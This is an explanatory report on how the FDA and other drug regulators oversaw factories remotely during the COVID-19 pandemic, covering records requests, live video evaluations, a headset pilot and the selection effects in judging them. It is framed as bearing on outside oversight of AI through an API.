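# Remote assessments by drug regulators during the COVID-19 pandemic, and what they suggest about overseeing AI through an API

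## What drug inspectors look for, and what stopped in March 2020

A remote regulatory assessment, a term from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is an examination of a drug factory or other regulated site, or of its records, done entirely from a distance. In the European Union's counterpart, the distant assessment, regulators judge a site from documents, interviews and video. Before 2020 the FDA had the legal power to demand records from drug makers but seldom used it in place of a visit. Then the COVID-19 pandemic halted travel, and regulators had to find out how much they could learn about a factory without visiting it. Their experience also bears on the oversight of AI, because outside examiners often have access to a model only through an application programming interface (API), which carries their inputs to the model and its outputs back, and never see the developer's internal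 records or meet its staff.

### Why regulators examine the factory

Patients cannot tell by looking at a tablet whether it contains the right dose. Laboratory tests give only limited assurance, because testing a tablet destroys it and manufacturers therefore test only a few. The FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in every thousand were faulty, the batch would hold 2,000 bad tablets, and a random sample of 100 would still miss all of them about nine times in ten.

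Regulators therefore write rules for how medicines are made as well as for the medicines themselves. These binding rules, called good manufacturing practice (GMP), cover the state of the buildings, equipment calibration, staff training, the quality of raw materials, product testing, documentation and how a firm investigates its own failures. Under American law, a drug made in breach of GMP counts as "adulterated" even if the drug itself has no defect, and the FDA can ask a court to seize it without proving one. Inspectors mostly try to establish whether a plant is under control, and only occasionally have a defective product as evidence.

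Poor control of a drug plant can seriously harm patients. In December 2022 the FDA began investigating an outbreak of drug-resistant infections from contaminated eye drops. The infections blinded some patients and killed others. Inspectors found, among other faults, that staff at the plant had not followed procedures to prevent microbial contamination.

That case appears in *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress. The report also describes the three main kinds of FDA drug inspection. In a preapproval inspection, which takes place before a new brand-name or generic drug goes on sale, inspectors check that the data in the firm's application are authentic and that the plant can make the product as described. A surveillance inspection is a routine check on a plant whose drugs are already on the market. A for-cause inspection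 follows a specific concern, such as a complaint or a report of a defective product, or checks whether a firm has fixed problems found in an earlier inspection.

The FDA inspects only some drug plants each year. In fiscal 2019 it had about 4,200 sites in its catalogue and carried out about 1,700 inspections, ranking plants by risk to decide which to inspect first for surveillance. It can also skip a preapproval inspection if the plant has a satisfactory record with a similar or more complex product.

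### An ordinary inspection

Before a surveillance inspection, FDA staff compile a file on the plant's past inspections, recalls and customer complaints. *Drug Manufacturing Inspections* (2017), the FDA's instructions to its inspectors, divides a plant's work into six systems: quality, facilities and equipment, materials, production, packaging and labelling, and laboratory control. A full inspection covers at least four of them and an abbreviated one at least two, always including quality. Inspectors may therefore leave whole systems unexamined until the next visit.

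FDA inspectors begin a visit by showing their credentials and a written notice. Section 704 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, quoted in the FDA's *Analysts on Inspection* (2019), then authorises them to enter the factory at reasonable times. A manager or other knowledgeable employee should stay with the inspector throughout, according to the FDA's *What should I expect during an inspection?*. Registrar Corp, a firm that advises manufacturers, says the lead inspector usually explains the purpose of the visit next, and the team then tours the site before examining it more closely.

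On the manufacturing floor, inspectors compare what people do with the firm's written procedures. The FDA tells them to verify this "through observation whenever possible", and repeats the instruction for each of the six systems. They look at how workers clean equipment between products, where rejected materials are kept, and whether the layout and air handling keep dust from one drug out of another. On a preapproval inspection, they also watch the processing lines and compare them with the description in the application.

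Inspectors also check records. Under the FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), the current staff instructions for that type of visit, they trace the summary tables a firm filed back to the raw data in laboratory notebooks, instrument files, and chromatograms, which are the traces an instrument produces when it separates a sample into its components. They check data integrity, meaning whether records are complete, original and true. Warning signs include correction fluid on original pages, backdated results, repeated tests of one sample without good reason, and results for tests that nobody ran. Inspectors also consider whether the plant can do the work it claims. If it can't, a "shadow factory" unknown to the FDA may be making the batches, and production records may reveal this.

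Inspectors question staff as they review records. They may interview the engineer who led the work showing that the process is reliable, and if figures don't match, they identify the employees involved. At the end they list significant faults on a form known as the 483. The entries must be specific, so an inspector may not write "inadequate" without explaining why and how. The field office files a full report within 45 days and proposes one of three outcomes. "No action indicated" means few or no faults. "Voluntary action indicated" leaves the corrections to the firm. "Official action indicated" means the deficiencies warrant regulatory action. The FDA may then send a warning letter, its formal notice of serious violations, or issue an import alert, which lets border staff detain a firm's products without examining each shipment. It can also seek a seizure or injunction in court or, in a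 preapproval case, withhold approval.

Some of these steps are easier to do remotely than others. A firm can send copies of its batch records, an engineer can answer questions by video, and an official can write up faults from anywhere. But inspectors have to be on site to tour the plant, watch work under way and collect samples by hand. They also have to visit in person to surprise a firm, although the FDA did this mainly in the United States. Its inspectors generally announced foreign visits in advance and relied on the inspected firm for interpreters, a weakness that the GAO had criticised before the pandemic.

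Inspectors can do only part of their review of records remotely. The FDA distinguishes between the factual and contextual integrity of a firm's data. Data have factual integrity if they are original and match what the firm submitted. They have contextual integrity if the surrounding records support them, for instance if the firm did not leave out a failing result from the same day's tests. A remote reviewer can check a figure against the file behind it. Checking the context also requires related files, and a reviewer who does not know they exist has to rely on the firm to send them. An inspector in the laboratory can see other notebooks on the shelf and ask for them.

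### The stop and the slow recovery

In March 2020 the FDA paused all inspections except those it considered "mission critical". The GAO compiled the counts below from FDA data. The fiscal year runs from October to September, so fiscal 2020 includes more than five months of normal work.

| Fiscal year | Foreign inspections | Domestic inspections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 977 | 694 | 1,671 |
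| 2020 | 374 | 376 | 750 |
| 2021 | 59 | 306 | 365 |
| 2022 | 276 | 487 | 763 |
| 2023 | 621 | 444 | 1,065 |

The annual totals make the drop look smaller than it was. *FDA Drug Manufacturing Oversight During Covid-19*, by Giaquinto, Auchincloss and Schnedar, cites an earlier GAO report, which found that the FDA made 52 domestic and three foreign inspections between March and the start of October 2020. In the same months of each of the two previous years, it had made about 400 domestic and more than 600 foreign inspections. The loss was heaviest in India and China, which have nearly 40 per cent of the foreign plants that supply the American market. Inspections in India fell from 305 in fiscal 2019 to nine in fiscal 2021, and in China from 167 to 25.

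Domestic inspections restarted on a limited basis in July 2020, depending on local infection risk, and returned to normal in July 2021. Foreign inspections began to return to normal in March 2022, except in China, where inspectors made only 17 visits that fiscal year. In fiscal 2023 the total number of inspections was still 36 per cent below that of 2019. By then the FDA was held back more by a shortage of inspectors than by limits on travel. Drug inspector vacancies rose from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024, and about 63 per cent of the inspectors employed in May 2024 had joined within the previous five years. In March 2026 the agency was still reporting to the GAO on its efforts to fill the vacancies.

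Drug approvals held up better than inspections did. According to FDA figures that Giaquinto and colleagues cite, about 600 applications for medical products between March 2020 and March 2021 needed an inspection or equivalent oversight, yet only 48 drug products were late solely because nobody could carry out a GMP inspection. These figures measure delays, so they don't show whether the FDA would have reached the same decisions after a visit.

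### What the FDA used instead

The FDA relied on four substitutes for its own inspections. It used inspection reports from other countries' regulators. It sent mandatory records requests under section 704(a)(4) of the Act on a larger scale than ever before. From April 2021 it offered remote interactive evaluations, which were voluntary assessments by live video, teleconference and screen sharing. It also tested more of the high-risk drugs arriving at the border from plants whose inspections it had postponed, though it acknowledged that these tests cannot confirm that a plant meets quality standards.

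Other regulators' reports differ from the rest because an inspector visited the plant. Since 2012 American law has allowed the FDA to recognise inspections by foreign authorities that it judges capable of meeting American requirements, and the FDA has mutual recognition agreements with European regulators. In place of its own inspections, it accepted about 100 of their reports on plants in their own countries in fiscal 2019 and more than 160 in fiscal 2020. In March 2020 it also began to accept their reports on plants elsewhere, including in India and China.

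The pandemic also kept European inspectors from travelling. According to the GAO, the FDA used those reports for plants in third countries about 30 times in fiscal 2021 and fewer than five times in fiscal 2023. The FDA inspects more plants in India and China than any other regulator does, and factories there often run separate lines or buildings for the European and American markets, so a European report may cover a line that doesn't supply the American market. The FDA had to check reports from regulators without such an agreement case by case, and one of these reports was three pages long with few details. Borrowed reports therefore eased the shortage mainly in Europe, and they don't show whether documents and video can replace a visit.

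### How to tell whether remote review works

The important measure for safety is the percentage of faults found in a visit that remote review would also catch. Counting documents reviewed or approvals granted on time does not measure this. If a visit to a group of plants would find 50 serious faults and remote review of the same plants catches 30 of them, the share is 60 per cent. Inspectors miss faults too, so a share of 100 per cent would mean only that remote review catches every fault a visit would. Remote reviewers may also catch faults that visitors overlook, and a fair comparison would count those separately.

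Nobody can calculate the share from plants examined in only one way, because the faults a visit would have found there are unknown. Comparing the fault rate in remote reviews with the rate in inspections of other plants would give a result that depends on which plants are in each group. The rates could differ because of which sites regulators examined rather than how they examined them, which is called a selection effect.

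The share of FDA inspections, none of them remote, that ended in official action indicated rose from 13 per cent in fiscal 2019 to 30 per cent in fiscal 2021. The number of serious outcomes did not rise. The GAO points to a change in the mix of inspections. With routine surveillance largely suspended, for-cause inspections made up more of the total, and they are more likely to find problems because they are prompted by signs of problems. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that 40 per cent of for-cause inspections and 10 per cent of all others end in official action. The overall rate is then 13 per cent if one inspection in ten is for-cause and 30 per cent if two in three are, even if factories are no worse and inspectors no stricter.

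A regulator's choice of which plants to review remotely can bias the results in either direction. A regulator that uses video assessments only for plants with good records will find few faults by video, while one that requests records from firms already under suspicion will find many.

Examining the same plants both ways removes that problem only if the plants for the second examination are chosen independently of the first. Suppose 100 plants have serious faults, remote review flags 60 of them, and inspectors then visit just those 60. Remote review will have caught every bad plant the inspectors confirm, so it will appear to miss nothing, even though it missed the other 40. A sound test would send inspectors to a random sample of the remotely reviewed plants, whether or not they were flagged. The inspectors would have to go soon, before the firms had time to repair or conceal much, and without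 having read the remote findings, which would show them where to look.

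## Records requests by the FDA: judging a plant from its documents

The FDA relied on records requests more than any other remote tool, and they were the only kind of remote regulatory assessment that a drug maker could not decline. In fiscal 2021 the agency completed more records reviews than inspections.

### The legal power

Congress gave the FDA the power to request records in the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012, mainly to make inspections more efficient as drug production moved abroad. The power is now in section 704(a)(4) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The current U.S. Code requires a drug maker to provide, on request, any records or other information that an inspector could examine on site, "in advance of or in lieu of an inspection". The firm bears the cost, and the FDA must keep its requests within reasonable limits. Amendments in 2022 extended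 the power to makers of medical devices and to clinical research sites, and required the FDA to give a reason for each request.

A firm that refuses a records request takes the same legal risk as one that turns an inspector away. *Drug CGMP During COVID-19* (Oyster, Williams and Ryan, 2022) explains that refusing access to the records is itself a prohibited act. The FDA also treats delivering records late or redacting them unreasonably as delaying or limiting an inspection. Any drug from a plant that does this counts as adulterated, even if the agency has found no breach of GMP there.

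### Use before the pandemic

The GAO found that before 2020 the FDA had requested records from 10 plants instead of visiting them. The plants were in countries such as Colombia, Egypt and Pakistan, and the FDA would not routinely inspect them because of travel warnings. The FDA more commonly requested records ahead of a visit. According to FDA slides published by the Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance (2020), a trade association, staff "routinely" asked foreign plants for records before the pandemic.

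In a six-month test, the FDA had also requested records ahead of 104 foreign surveillance inspections already on its schedule. It asked every plant for the same six types of document, which inspectors typically read on the first day of a visit. Most plants sent complete and accurate records on time, and only a handful asked for clarification or more time. The FDA then surveyed its inspectors on 67 of these inspections and on 43 control inspections without advance records. The inspectors found the documents useful for planning most visits and could concentrate on the riskier parts of a plant. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA Pilot Finds That Advance Records Yield More Inspection Findings*, a trade press report, inspectors found more faults but did not finish any sooner.

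These results are good evidence for reading records before a visit. They provide little evidence about whether records can replace a visit, because an inspector went to every plant in the test. The firms also knew that the inspector would soon arrive and could compare the copies with the originals, so they had a strong reason to send accurate copies.

### How a request runs

The FDA sends the firm a list of the records it wants. It may ask for most of what an inspector would read on a preapproval or surveillance visit, or for something narrower, such as evidence that the firm tests for one contaminant. At first many firms replied by email and had to split large sets of records across several messages because of attachment limits. The agency later made more use of a file-sharing platform. Follow-up questions went mostly by email.

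Records reviews that gather the information an inspection normally would are done largely by the same investigators who inspect plants. FDA officials told the GAO that such a review takes about as long as an inspection, apart from the travel. Remote reviews therefore save an agency short of investigators little time beyond the travel.

FDA inspectors list the faults they find at a plant on a Form 483. A records request does not end with one, and in the first year of the pandemic the agency had no regular substitute. Some companies learned of a problem only when the FDA declined to approve their drug. One was Alkermes. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that the FDA turned down the company's treatment for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder after a records review found problems with tablet coating at its Ohio plant. On 1 February 2021 the agency said that it would share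 such findings and consider the firm's reply before deciding on an application, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA To Share Remote Assessment Findings And Mull Replies*. By the middle of that year it was routinely sending a list of deficiencies at the end of a review, and its final guidance of June 2025 kept this practice.

### Reviews in place of inspections

The FDA carried out nearly 600 records reviews in fiscal 2021 to support decisions on drug applications or surveillance. About half, or roughly 300, concerned foreign plants, in a year when the agency made only 59 foreign inspections. The number of reviews fell once routine inspections resumed. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, more than two-thirds of the reviews concerned foreign plants, most often in China and India.

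FDA slides published by PQRI (2021), a research institute for drug quality, show that records reviews for applications since March 2020 had led to 256 recommendations to approve and 58 to withhold approval, so nearly one in five was unfavourable. Together with the Alkermes case, this is fair evidence that experienced staff can find serious manufacturing problems in documents alone.

The 256 favourable recommendations are harder to interpret. Some of those plants may have had faults that an inspector on site would have seen, and the slides contain no comparison with later inspections. A selection effect may also have skewed the share of refusals.

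### The search for methanol and diethylene glycol

The FDA also sent records requests to look for particular hazards. The largest campaign concerned hand sanitizer, which American law treats as an over-the-counter drug. Demand soared in early 2020, and the authorities loosened standards to speed up production. The FDA then found a sharp increase in products labelled as containing ethanol that also contained methanol, a toxic alcohol that the body can absorb through the skin. Daily Intake's *FDA Places All Alcohol-Based Hand Sanitizers from Mexico on Import Alert* (2021) lists blindness, heart problems and deaths among the reported effects. The labels usually did not list methanol, so buyers had no warning.

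The FDA first found the problem through laboratory tests. Between April and December 2020 it analysed sanitizers from Mexico and found that 84 per cent of the samples broke its rules. More than half contained toxic ingredients at dangerous levels, according to the American Hospital Association's *FDA steps up scrutiny of hand sanitizer products from Mexico* (2021). RAPS's *FDA puts all Mexican hand sanitizers on import alert* describes samples from one firm in Jalisco that were labelled as 70 per cent ethanol but contained 1.4 per cent ethanol and 63 per cent methanol.

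Testing can show that a hand sanitizer is dangerous, but not how methanol got into it. *4E Global SAPI de CV* (2020), a warning letter the FDA sent to a Mexican manufacturer in October 2020, asked the company to investigate how methanol had replaced ethanol. It also asked for a list of every raw material and supplier, an account of every batch shipped to the United States, and the complete batch records. By then a recall had been extended to all the sanitizer brands concerned.

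On 26 January 2021 the FDA put all alcohol-based sanitizers from Mexico on import alert. Citeline's *Deadly COVID-19 Hand Sanitizer Production Surge Prompted US FDA's New Import Alert* reports that the agency created a new category of import alert for contaminated sanitizers.

Border tests cover only a tiny part of what enters the country, so the FDA also sent sanitizer makers about 700 records requests, asking whether they ran the required tests for contaminants and followed its guidance. The FDA could then assess whether a maker checked its alcohol for methanol, even if the maker's products had never been sampled.

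The first warning letters based on records requests followed in 2021. Oyster and colleagues counted 12 of them through February 2022, ten to foreign firms and two to American ones. Most went to makers of over-the-counter products, though the count does not separate sanitizers from the rest. The letters often cited firms for not testing finished products properly, not testing incoming raw materials to establish their identity, and having weak evidence that a product would last until its expiry date. Both American firms received letters because they had not answered the records requests.

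Over the same two years, the FDA sent 58 letters to makers or importers of sanitizer based on sample tests, far more than it sent based on records. But most of these cited only the general duty to follow GMP, while the letters based on records named the specific rules the firm had broken and were closer to what an inspection would produce. Sample tests were a better way for the FDA to find bad products, but it could learn more from records about the missing controls behind them.

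The FDA inspected some firms or put them on import alert because of how they handled its records requests. Global Sanitizers, an American company, did not respond to two requests, and the FDA sent inspectors. BBC Group, in China, supplied inconsistent records. The agency put the firm on import alert and then inspected the plant, where it found several GMP violations. This is the clearest case of an inspection confirming a suspicion raised by documents, but it does not show how many bad plants had sent in records that looked fine.

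The FDA continued its work on sanitizers after the emergency. In March 2024 it put Shenzhen Shierjie Biological Engineering, a Chinese manufacturer, on import alert after the company failed to answer several records requests. Firms also sometimes give the FDA evidence against themselves. In April 2024 Aruba Aloe Balm recalled a sanitizer spray in which the FDA had identified methanol from information the company provided, though possibly not in response to a formal records request.

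The second campaign followed a worse disaster in 2022 and 2023, when cough, allergy and pain medicines contaminated with the poisons diethylene glycol or ethylene glycol were associated with more than 300 deaths outside the United States, mostly of children under five. The FDA sent about 170 requests to makers of oral liquids to find out whether they tested for diethylene glycol. It also sent two requests to makers it had never inspected that produced sterile products such as eye drops.

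In each campaign the FDA knew the contaminant and the test a careful manufacturer would run, so reviewers could ask a question with a short answer. The GAO's figures do not show how many of the 700 sanitizer makers or the 170 makers of oral liquids gave a satisfactory answer.

### What went wrong in practice

For its 2024 report, the GAO interviewed six industry groups and ten current or former FDA investigators about records requests. The industry groups speak for the firms under review, and the GAO warns that the ten investigators do not represent all their colleagues, but the groups and the investigators described much the same problems.

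All six industry groups said that firms struggled to understand the scope and purpose of the requests. Three said that companies sometimes sent a large volume of records, hoping to include the right ones. Three investigators said that the volume was hard to review, and three said that firms had sent the wrong documents. All six groups also said that firms could not tell when a review was over or whether it had found violations, and four said this left companies unsure of their standing with the regulator.

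The earlier test had gone much more smoothly, probably because it required less. The six standard documents were easy to identify, and an inspector would soon arrive who could ask for anything missing. During the pandemic, a request often had to replace a whole inspection. An inspector on site who receives the wrong file can point to the right one within a minute, but the same correction by email might take several rounds of messages.

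All six industry groups and four of the investigators thought that some live contact, such as a telephone call, would make reviews more efficient, because the firm would know which records to send and the investigator could ask what the records meant. But while section 704(a)(4) obliges a firm to provide records and information, the FDA has no comparable power to make it join a live discussion remotely. The agency counts teleconferences as a form of remote interactive evaluation, which is voluntary, and FDA officials told the GAO that adding a call would make the mandatory review voluntary. One investigator said colleagues hesitated to propose calls because the firm could then decline to participate.

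The FDA generally sent a records request before starting a remote interactive evaluation. For an ordinary records review, though, investigators had to choose between a mandatory records request and a voluntary evaluation in which they could talk to the firm. In its budget requests for fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025, the agency asked Congress for the power to require interactive evaluations.

### What a firm's documents can prove

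A reviewer can draw different conclusions from different replies.

| The firm's reply | What the reviewer can conclude | What the FDA did |
|---|---|---|
| None | The firm has broken the law; the state of the plant is unknown | Inspected Global Sanitizers; put Shenzhen Shierjie on import alert |
| Records that conflict with each other | Some of the records are wrong | Put BBC Group on import alert, then inspected it |
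| Records without a required test or procedure | The firm did not do the work, or cannot show that it did | Sent warning letters citing the specific rules |
| Complete and consistent records | The plant is under control, or somebody has invented the records | Has no reason to act on the records alone |

A records request is good at catching carelessness and ignorance, which were probably common among companies that had only just begun to make sanitizer. It is much worse at catching fraud, and a dishonest firm has time to prepare its answer. Suppose that two sanitizer makers never test their alcohol for methanol. The first sends its real batch records, and the reviewer sees that the test is missing. The second makes up a page of plausible results, which looks the same to the reviewer as records from a firm that ran the test.

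Reviewers can also wrongly fault a well-run plant if it misunderstands the request and sends the wrong files, since it may appear to lack a test it runs every day. Investigators complained about receiving the wrong documents, which suggests that this was a real risk.

Some faults hardly show up in documents. The design and construction of buildings were among the most common subjects of warning letters after inspections, but Oyster and colleagues found that letters based on records requests seldom mentioned them. They also argue that remote assessments are less likely to reveal faults in data integrity. Detecting these faults often means studying a laboratory's metadata and audit trails, which printed results don't include. Metadata record details such as when a computer created a file and under whose login, and audit trails log every later change.

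Oyster and colleagues write that such a review "can only be performed on-site", which may be too strong. Ropes & Gray, the law firm where all three worked, lists read-only access to certain electronic databases as one form a remote assessment can take. An examiner with such access to a laboratory system could in principle follow an audit trail remotely. The access would not help with paper notebooks, or with an instrument whose existence the manufacturer had concealed.

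### The FDA's later policy

Records requests were most clearly useful for a modest task, finding out whether a plant needed an inspection. Between fiscal 2021 and 2023 the FDA sent more than 500 of them to plants that had never had a surveillance inspection. More than 200 of these plants did not need one, for example because they made no drugs for the American market, and the FDA took them off its list.

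FDA officials told the GAO in 2024 that they did not plan to use records requests routinely in place of surveillance inspections unless travel was again restricted. A review takes the same investigators about as long as a visit, so the officials preferred that they spend the time on site. All ten investigators the GAO interviewed also preferred inspections, except in limited circumstances such as an application from a plant with a good record. The agency kept using records requests routinely to decide whether a plant needs an inspection, look into suspected violations, and support decisions on drug applications. It also planned to request records ahead of some foreign surveillance inspections in fiscal 2025, much as it had in its test before the pandemic.

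If the FDA takes regulatory action after a remote assessment, it will generally inspect the plant to confirm that the firm has corrected the faults, according to its draft guidance, *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2024). FDA officials expected the number of inspections prompted by specific concerns to stay above its pre-pandemic level, partly because they had to follow up on import alerts that resulted from records reviews.

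In May 2025 an executive order told the FDA to limit inspections before approval to what was necessary, to help bring drug manufacturing back to the United States. It also called for better routine oversight of foreign plants, and the FDA soon announced more unannounced inspections abroad. Ropes & Gray thought the agency might rely more on remote assessments when American firms moved or added production sites. The likely effect on remote assessments of foreign plants was less clear, because a records request alerts the firm and an unannounced inspection does not.

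The FDA's instructions for preapproval inspections, in force since 10 August 2026, keep this division between new applications and routine surveillance. Staff first assess the risks of the product and the plant. If these are low enough, they may rely on records requests, reports from foreign regulators or an interactive evaluation, and they order an inspection if the information falls short. For plants already supplying the market, the instructions do not count remote assessments as the inspections required by section 510(h) of the Act, which governs the routine surveillance schedule. These plants are still due for a visit even if their records have satisfied the FDA.

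Later inspections of the same plants could show how often the FDA's records reviews were right. The FDA publishes extensive data on its inspections, but the law firm Ropes & Gray noted that, as of mid-2025, the agency published nothing comparable on remote assessments. Outsiders therefore cannot check the reviews against the inspections.

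## Live video and screen sharing: the FDA's remote interactive evaluations

A reviewer who has only a firm's documents cannot watch anyone work and has to wait for answers. From April 2021, the FDA's remote interactive evaluations used live video and screen sharing, so reviewers could watch people work and get answers during the session.

The FDA set out the procedure in its guidance to industry, *Remote Interactive Evaluations of Drug Manufacturing and Bioresearch Monitoring Facilities* (2021). Companies had been waiting for the guidance, which the FDA published 13 months after pausing most inspections. The agency skipped the usual public consultation because of the emergency. Lindsay (2021), in *FDA Releases Long-Anticipated Guidance for Remote Interactive Evaluations of Drug Manufacturers*, described the guidance as a possible way forward for applicants who could not get a preapproval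 inspection.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The FDA chose which plants to evaluate and did not accept requests from firms. It could propose an evaluation in place of any type of drug inspection. For a new application, it did so only if live contact would help assess risks that reviewers had already identified and no data integrity concern called for an inspection. For a change to an approved drug, the plant also needed an acceptable inspection record. After a warning letter, the FDA would usually send inspectors.

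These conditions were sensible, since a video call is a poor way to examine a firm that may be inventing its records. They also produced a selection effect, because the FDA excluded the most suspect plants.

An FDA official began a remote evaluation by emailing or calling the plant's contact person to explain why the agency wanted one and to ask whether the firm was willing and able to take part. If the firm agreed, the two sides met briefly online to discuss the scope, the schedule, translation and how to share documents. They also checked the internet signal throughout the plant. FDA staff usually read the firm's main documents before the video sessions.

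The sessions usually took place during the plant's normal business hours. The FDA hosted the calls on its own Microsoft Teams, Zoom or Adobe Connect accounts for security reasons. It could not lend the firm equipment. It expected the plant to be running as far as possible, with the right employees available for interviews at the agreed times. FDA staff might ask to see workers weighing ingredients, cleaning equipment, taking samples or handling a sterile product. A firm could also provide pre-recorded video, but the FDA usually expected to watch the manufacturing live if the firm had a pending application for a biological product, a medicine generally derived from living material.

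Firms sent records electronically or opened them on a shared screen. They had to find a way to show paper files and any electronic system that outsiders could not view directly. Complying with requests for records during the evaluation was voluntary unless the FDA also issued a formal records request. If the video was too poor for a proper examination, the FDA could end the evaluation and carry out an inspection instead.

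At the end of an evaluation, FDA staff met the plant's management and usually presented a written list of observations. The firm had 15 working days to reply if it wanted the FDA to consider its answer in the current round of review. The FDA later sent the firm a copy of the final report. The agency could use the findings to approve a drug, to support a warning letter or import alert, or to decide that the plant needed an inspection after all.

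### Nine evaluations in three years

The GAO found that the FDA did only nine of these evaluations at human drug plants from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2023, all of them foreign, compared with nearly 600 records reviews in fiscal 2021 alone. Each evaluation concerned either an application for approval or a request for emergency use authorization, which allows temporary use of a product that the FDA has not approved. The count covers drugs under the FDA's main drug centre, so it leaves out vaccines and clinical research sites.

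Because taking part was voluntary, the FDA depended on firms that wanted something from it. A company waiting for approval of a new drug may get it later if it declines a video evaluation. A company that already sells an approved drug and has no application pending can decline and go on selling as before, while agreeing might expose a fault. The 2021 guidance allowed the FDA to use live video for routine surveillance, but none of the nine evaluations had that purpose.

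The need for consent therefore limited the tool to firms with a strong reason to cooperate and left out the plants that routine surveillance exists to check. The GAO counted only completed evaluations, not how many firms the FDA approached or how many refused. It also did not report what the FDA found in the nine evaluations, or whether inspectors later visited the same plants. Without those results, outsiders cannot estimate what share of faults live video caught.

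### Who controls the camera

FDA officials described some practical difficulties to the GAO. Staff in the United States had to work in the middle of the night to see Asian plants during business hours, and some evaluations needed interpreters. Sound and picture quality were not always good. Parts of some plants had no Wi-Fi, and in others thick walls or manufacturing equipment interfered with the signal. Better equipment could reduce some of these problems.

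Even with a good connection, the firm controlled the camera, so investigators could see only what it showed them. Officials told the GAO that this left them unsure whether they had a complete view of the plant's operations. An inspector on site can look through an open door on the way to the next room, or go back an hour later to see whether workers are still following the procedure. A remote reviewer has to ask for each view, and has to know enough about the plant to choose what to ask for.

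The FDA also has less legal power during a remote evaluation. It can take regulatory action if a firm refuses to let an inspector photograph equipment during an inspection, but not if the firm refuses to turn the camera towards the same equipment during a video tour.

With applicants, at least, the reviewer failing to ask to see something is probably a greater danger than the company openly refusing to show it. A firm can keep unofficial laboratory notebooks in a back room without having to refuse anything if the video tour never passes that room. A company that wants approval has good reason to turn the camera when asked, and if it refused, the FDA would know where to look on a later visit. The threat of a visit was weak in fiscal 2021, though, when the agency made few foreign inspections.

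The firm also knows when the FDA will be watching, because the two sides schedule the tour in advance and may time it to coincide with production of a particular drug. Most foreign inspections had the same weakness because the FDA announced them in advance, but an inspector on site could still depart from the agreed route.

Regulators with more experience of live video had similar problems. The GAO questioned seven foreign regulators, including the European Medicines Agency. Six had used live video during the pandemic, and all six cut back when they could travel again. Five described difficulties like the FDA's with time zones, Wi-Fi or seeing certain areas and details. Two said they could not observe employees' body language, such as signs of nervousness. So the FDA's poor opinion of live video doesn't seem to come only from its own limited experience.

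Ten current and former FDA investigators told the GAO that they generally preferred inspections to remote evaluations. This is a small sample, and because there were only nine remote evaluations, some of the ten had probably never taken part in one. Their preference still carries some weight, because remote evaluations would spare them travel, which FDA officials named as the biggest reason investigators leave the job.

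Remote work also saved the FDA little time apart from travel, because mostly the same investigators did it. In fiscal 2024, staff at the FDA's drug centre began leading the remote assessments for applications, which left field investigators more time for surveillance and for-cause inspections. Officials also planned to use live video more often for applications from plants with a good record.

### A camera on the inspector's head

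An inspector could wear the camera so that the firm doesn't control it. *Evaluation of a Pilot* (Baker, Cathey and Auclair, 2023) describes a test of this at a mock inspection that Hikma Pharmaceuticals hosted on 16 March 2022 at its generic drug plant in Columbus, Ohio. Baker and Cathey, both former FDA investigators, acted as the inspectors and wore a HoloLens 2, a Microsoft mixed-reality headset that combines digital images with the wearer's view of the room.

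Observers from the drug regulators of South Africa, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Uganda, and from the World Health Organization, followed the tour through Microsoft Teams. They could see what the wearer saw, ask questions and direct the wearer's attention to particular areas. The second inspector read the observers' messages on a phone or tablet and monitored the connection. The tour covered the quality laboratory, the manufacturing suites, and the shipping and receiving area.

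The headset gave a clear picture over strong Wi-Fi, even of distant objects. Over a mobile hotspot, reception was intermittent and the images were poor. Users also complained about the battery life and the amount of training needed, and the wearer could not tell when the connection had dropped. Documents were hard to review through the headset, so Baker and colleagues recommended obtaining copies and audit trail reports before the visit. Remote observers would then depend on the firm's copies for document review, which is where data integrity problems most often come to light.

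Five of the six observers answered a survey, and three of them called mixed reality useful for inspections. Respondents thought they could write all or part of their own inspection report from what they had seen. Several regulators had previously joined virtual audits in which a company employee led the tour, for instance with a phone camera, and they preferred having an inspector on site.

Baker and colleagues concluded that the method was feasible, and their evidence supports little more than that. They did not compare the faults that remote observers noticed with those the inspectors found in the plant, so the pilot does not show how much the observers missed. Conditions were also unusually good, because Hikma had volunteered, had hosted a virtual audit before and had already tested its Wi-Fi.

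Baker, Cathey and Auclair also had an interest in the result. Baker and Cathey worked for private consultancies that could gain business if remote audits spread. Auclair was at Northeastern University, whose staff ran the exercise with representatives of the Gates Foundation. The two inspectors and the university's lead researcher then interviewed the observers, who may have been polite about the project because they were talking to people who ran it.

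The headset solved the problem of camera control only because an inspector had traveled to the plant to wear it. It could spare other regulators the trip or let a specialist advise from a distance.

The FDA has since adopted a similar division of labour for some preapproval inspections. *Alternative Tools* (2025), its guidance on plants in pending applications, allows an expert elsewhere to join an inspection by video if the team on site needs the expertise and the expert cannot travel. An inspector on site takes part in every remote session, and the team confirms whatever the expert notices before leaving the plant. The firm must agree to the expert's involvement.

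The FDA is also taking part in an international trial of "collaborative hybrid" inspections, in which one country's regulator visits the plant and others connect remotely. By May 2024, the FDA had joined two, one on site and one remotely.

### From emergency measure to permanent policy

The 2021 guidance was temporary. Even while it was in effect, the FDA said that live evaluations did not replace inspections, according to *FDA guides on remote interactive evaluations for oversight of drug facilities* in Healthcare Purchasing News. In October 2021 the agency set up a working group to review all its remote methods, for medical devices, food and tobacco as well as drugs. This review led to a first draft of general guidance on remote regulatory assessments in July 2022.

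Later that year Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which extended the FDA's power to demand records and ordered it to issue guidance on how it would use that power. In January 2024 the FDA published a draft revised to match the new law. Congress had not granted the agency's request for the power to require live video.

The FDA issued the final guidance on 26 June 2025. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Final Guidance Addressing Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025) lists the main changes from the drafts, including a clearer distinction between mandatory and voluntary assessments and a clearer explanation of how the FDA obtains consent. In every request, the FDA now states which kind of assessment it wants and, if the assessment is mandatory, which law requires it.

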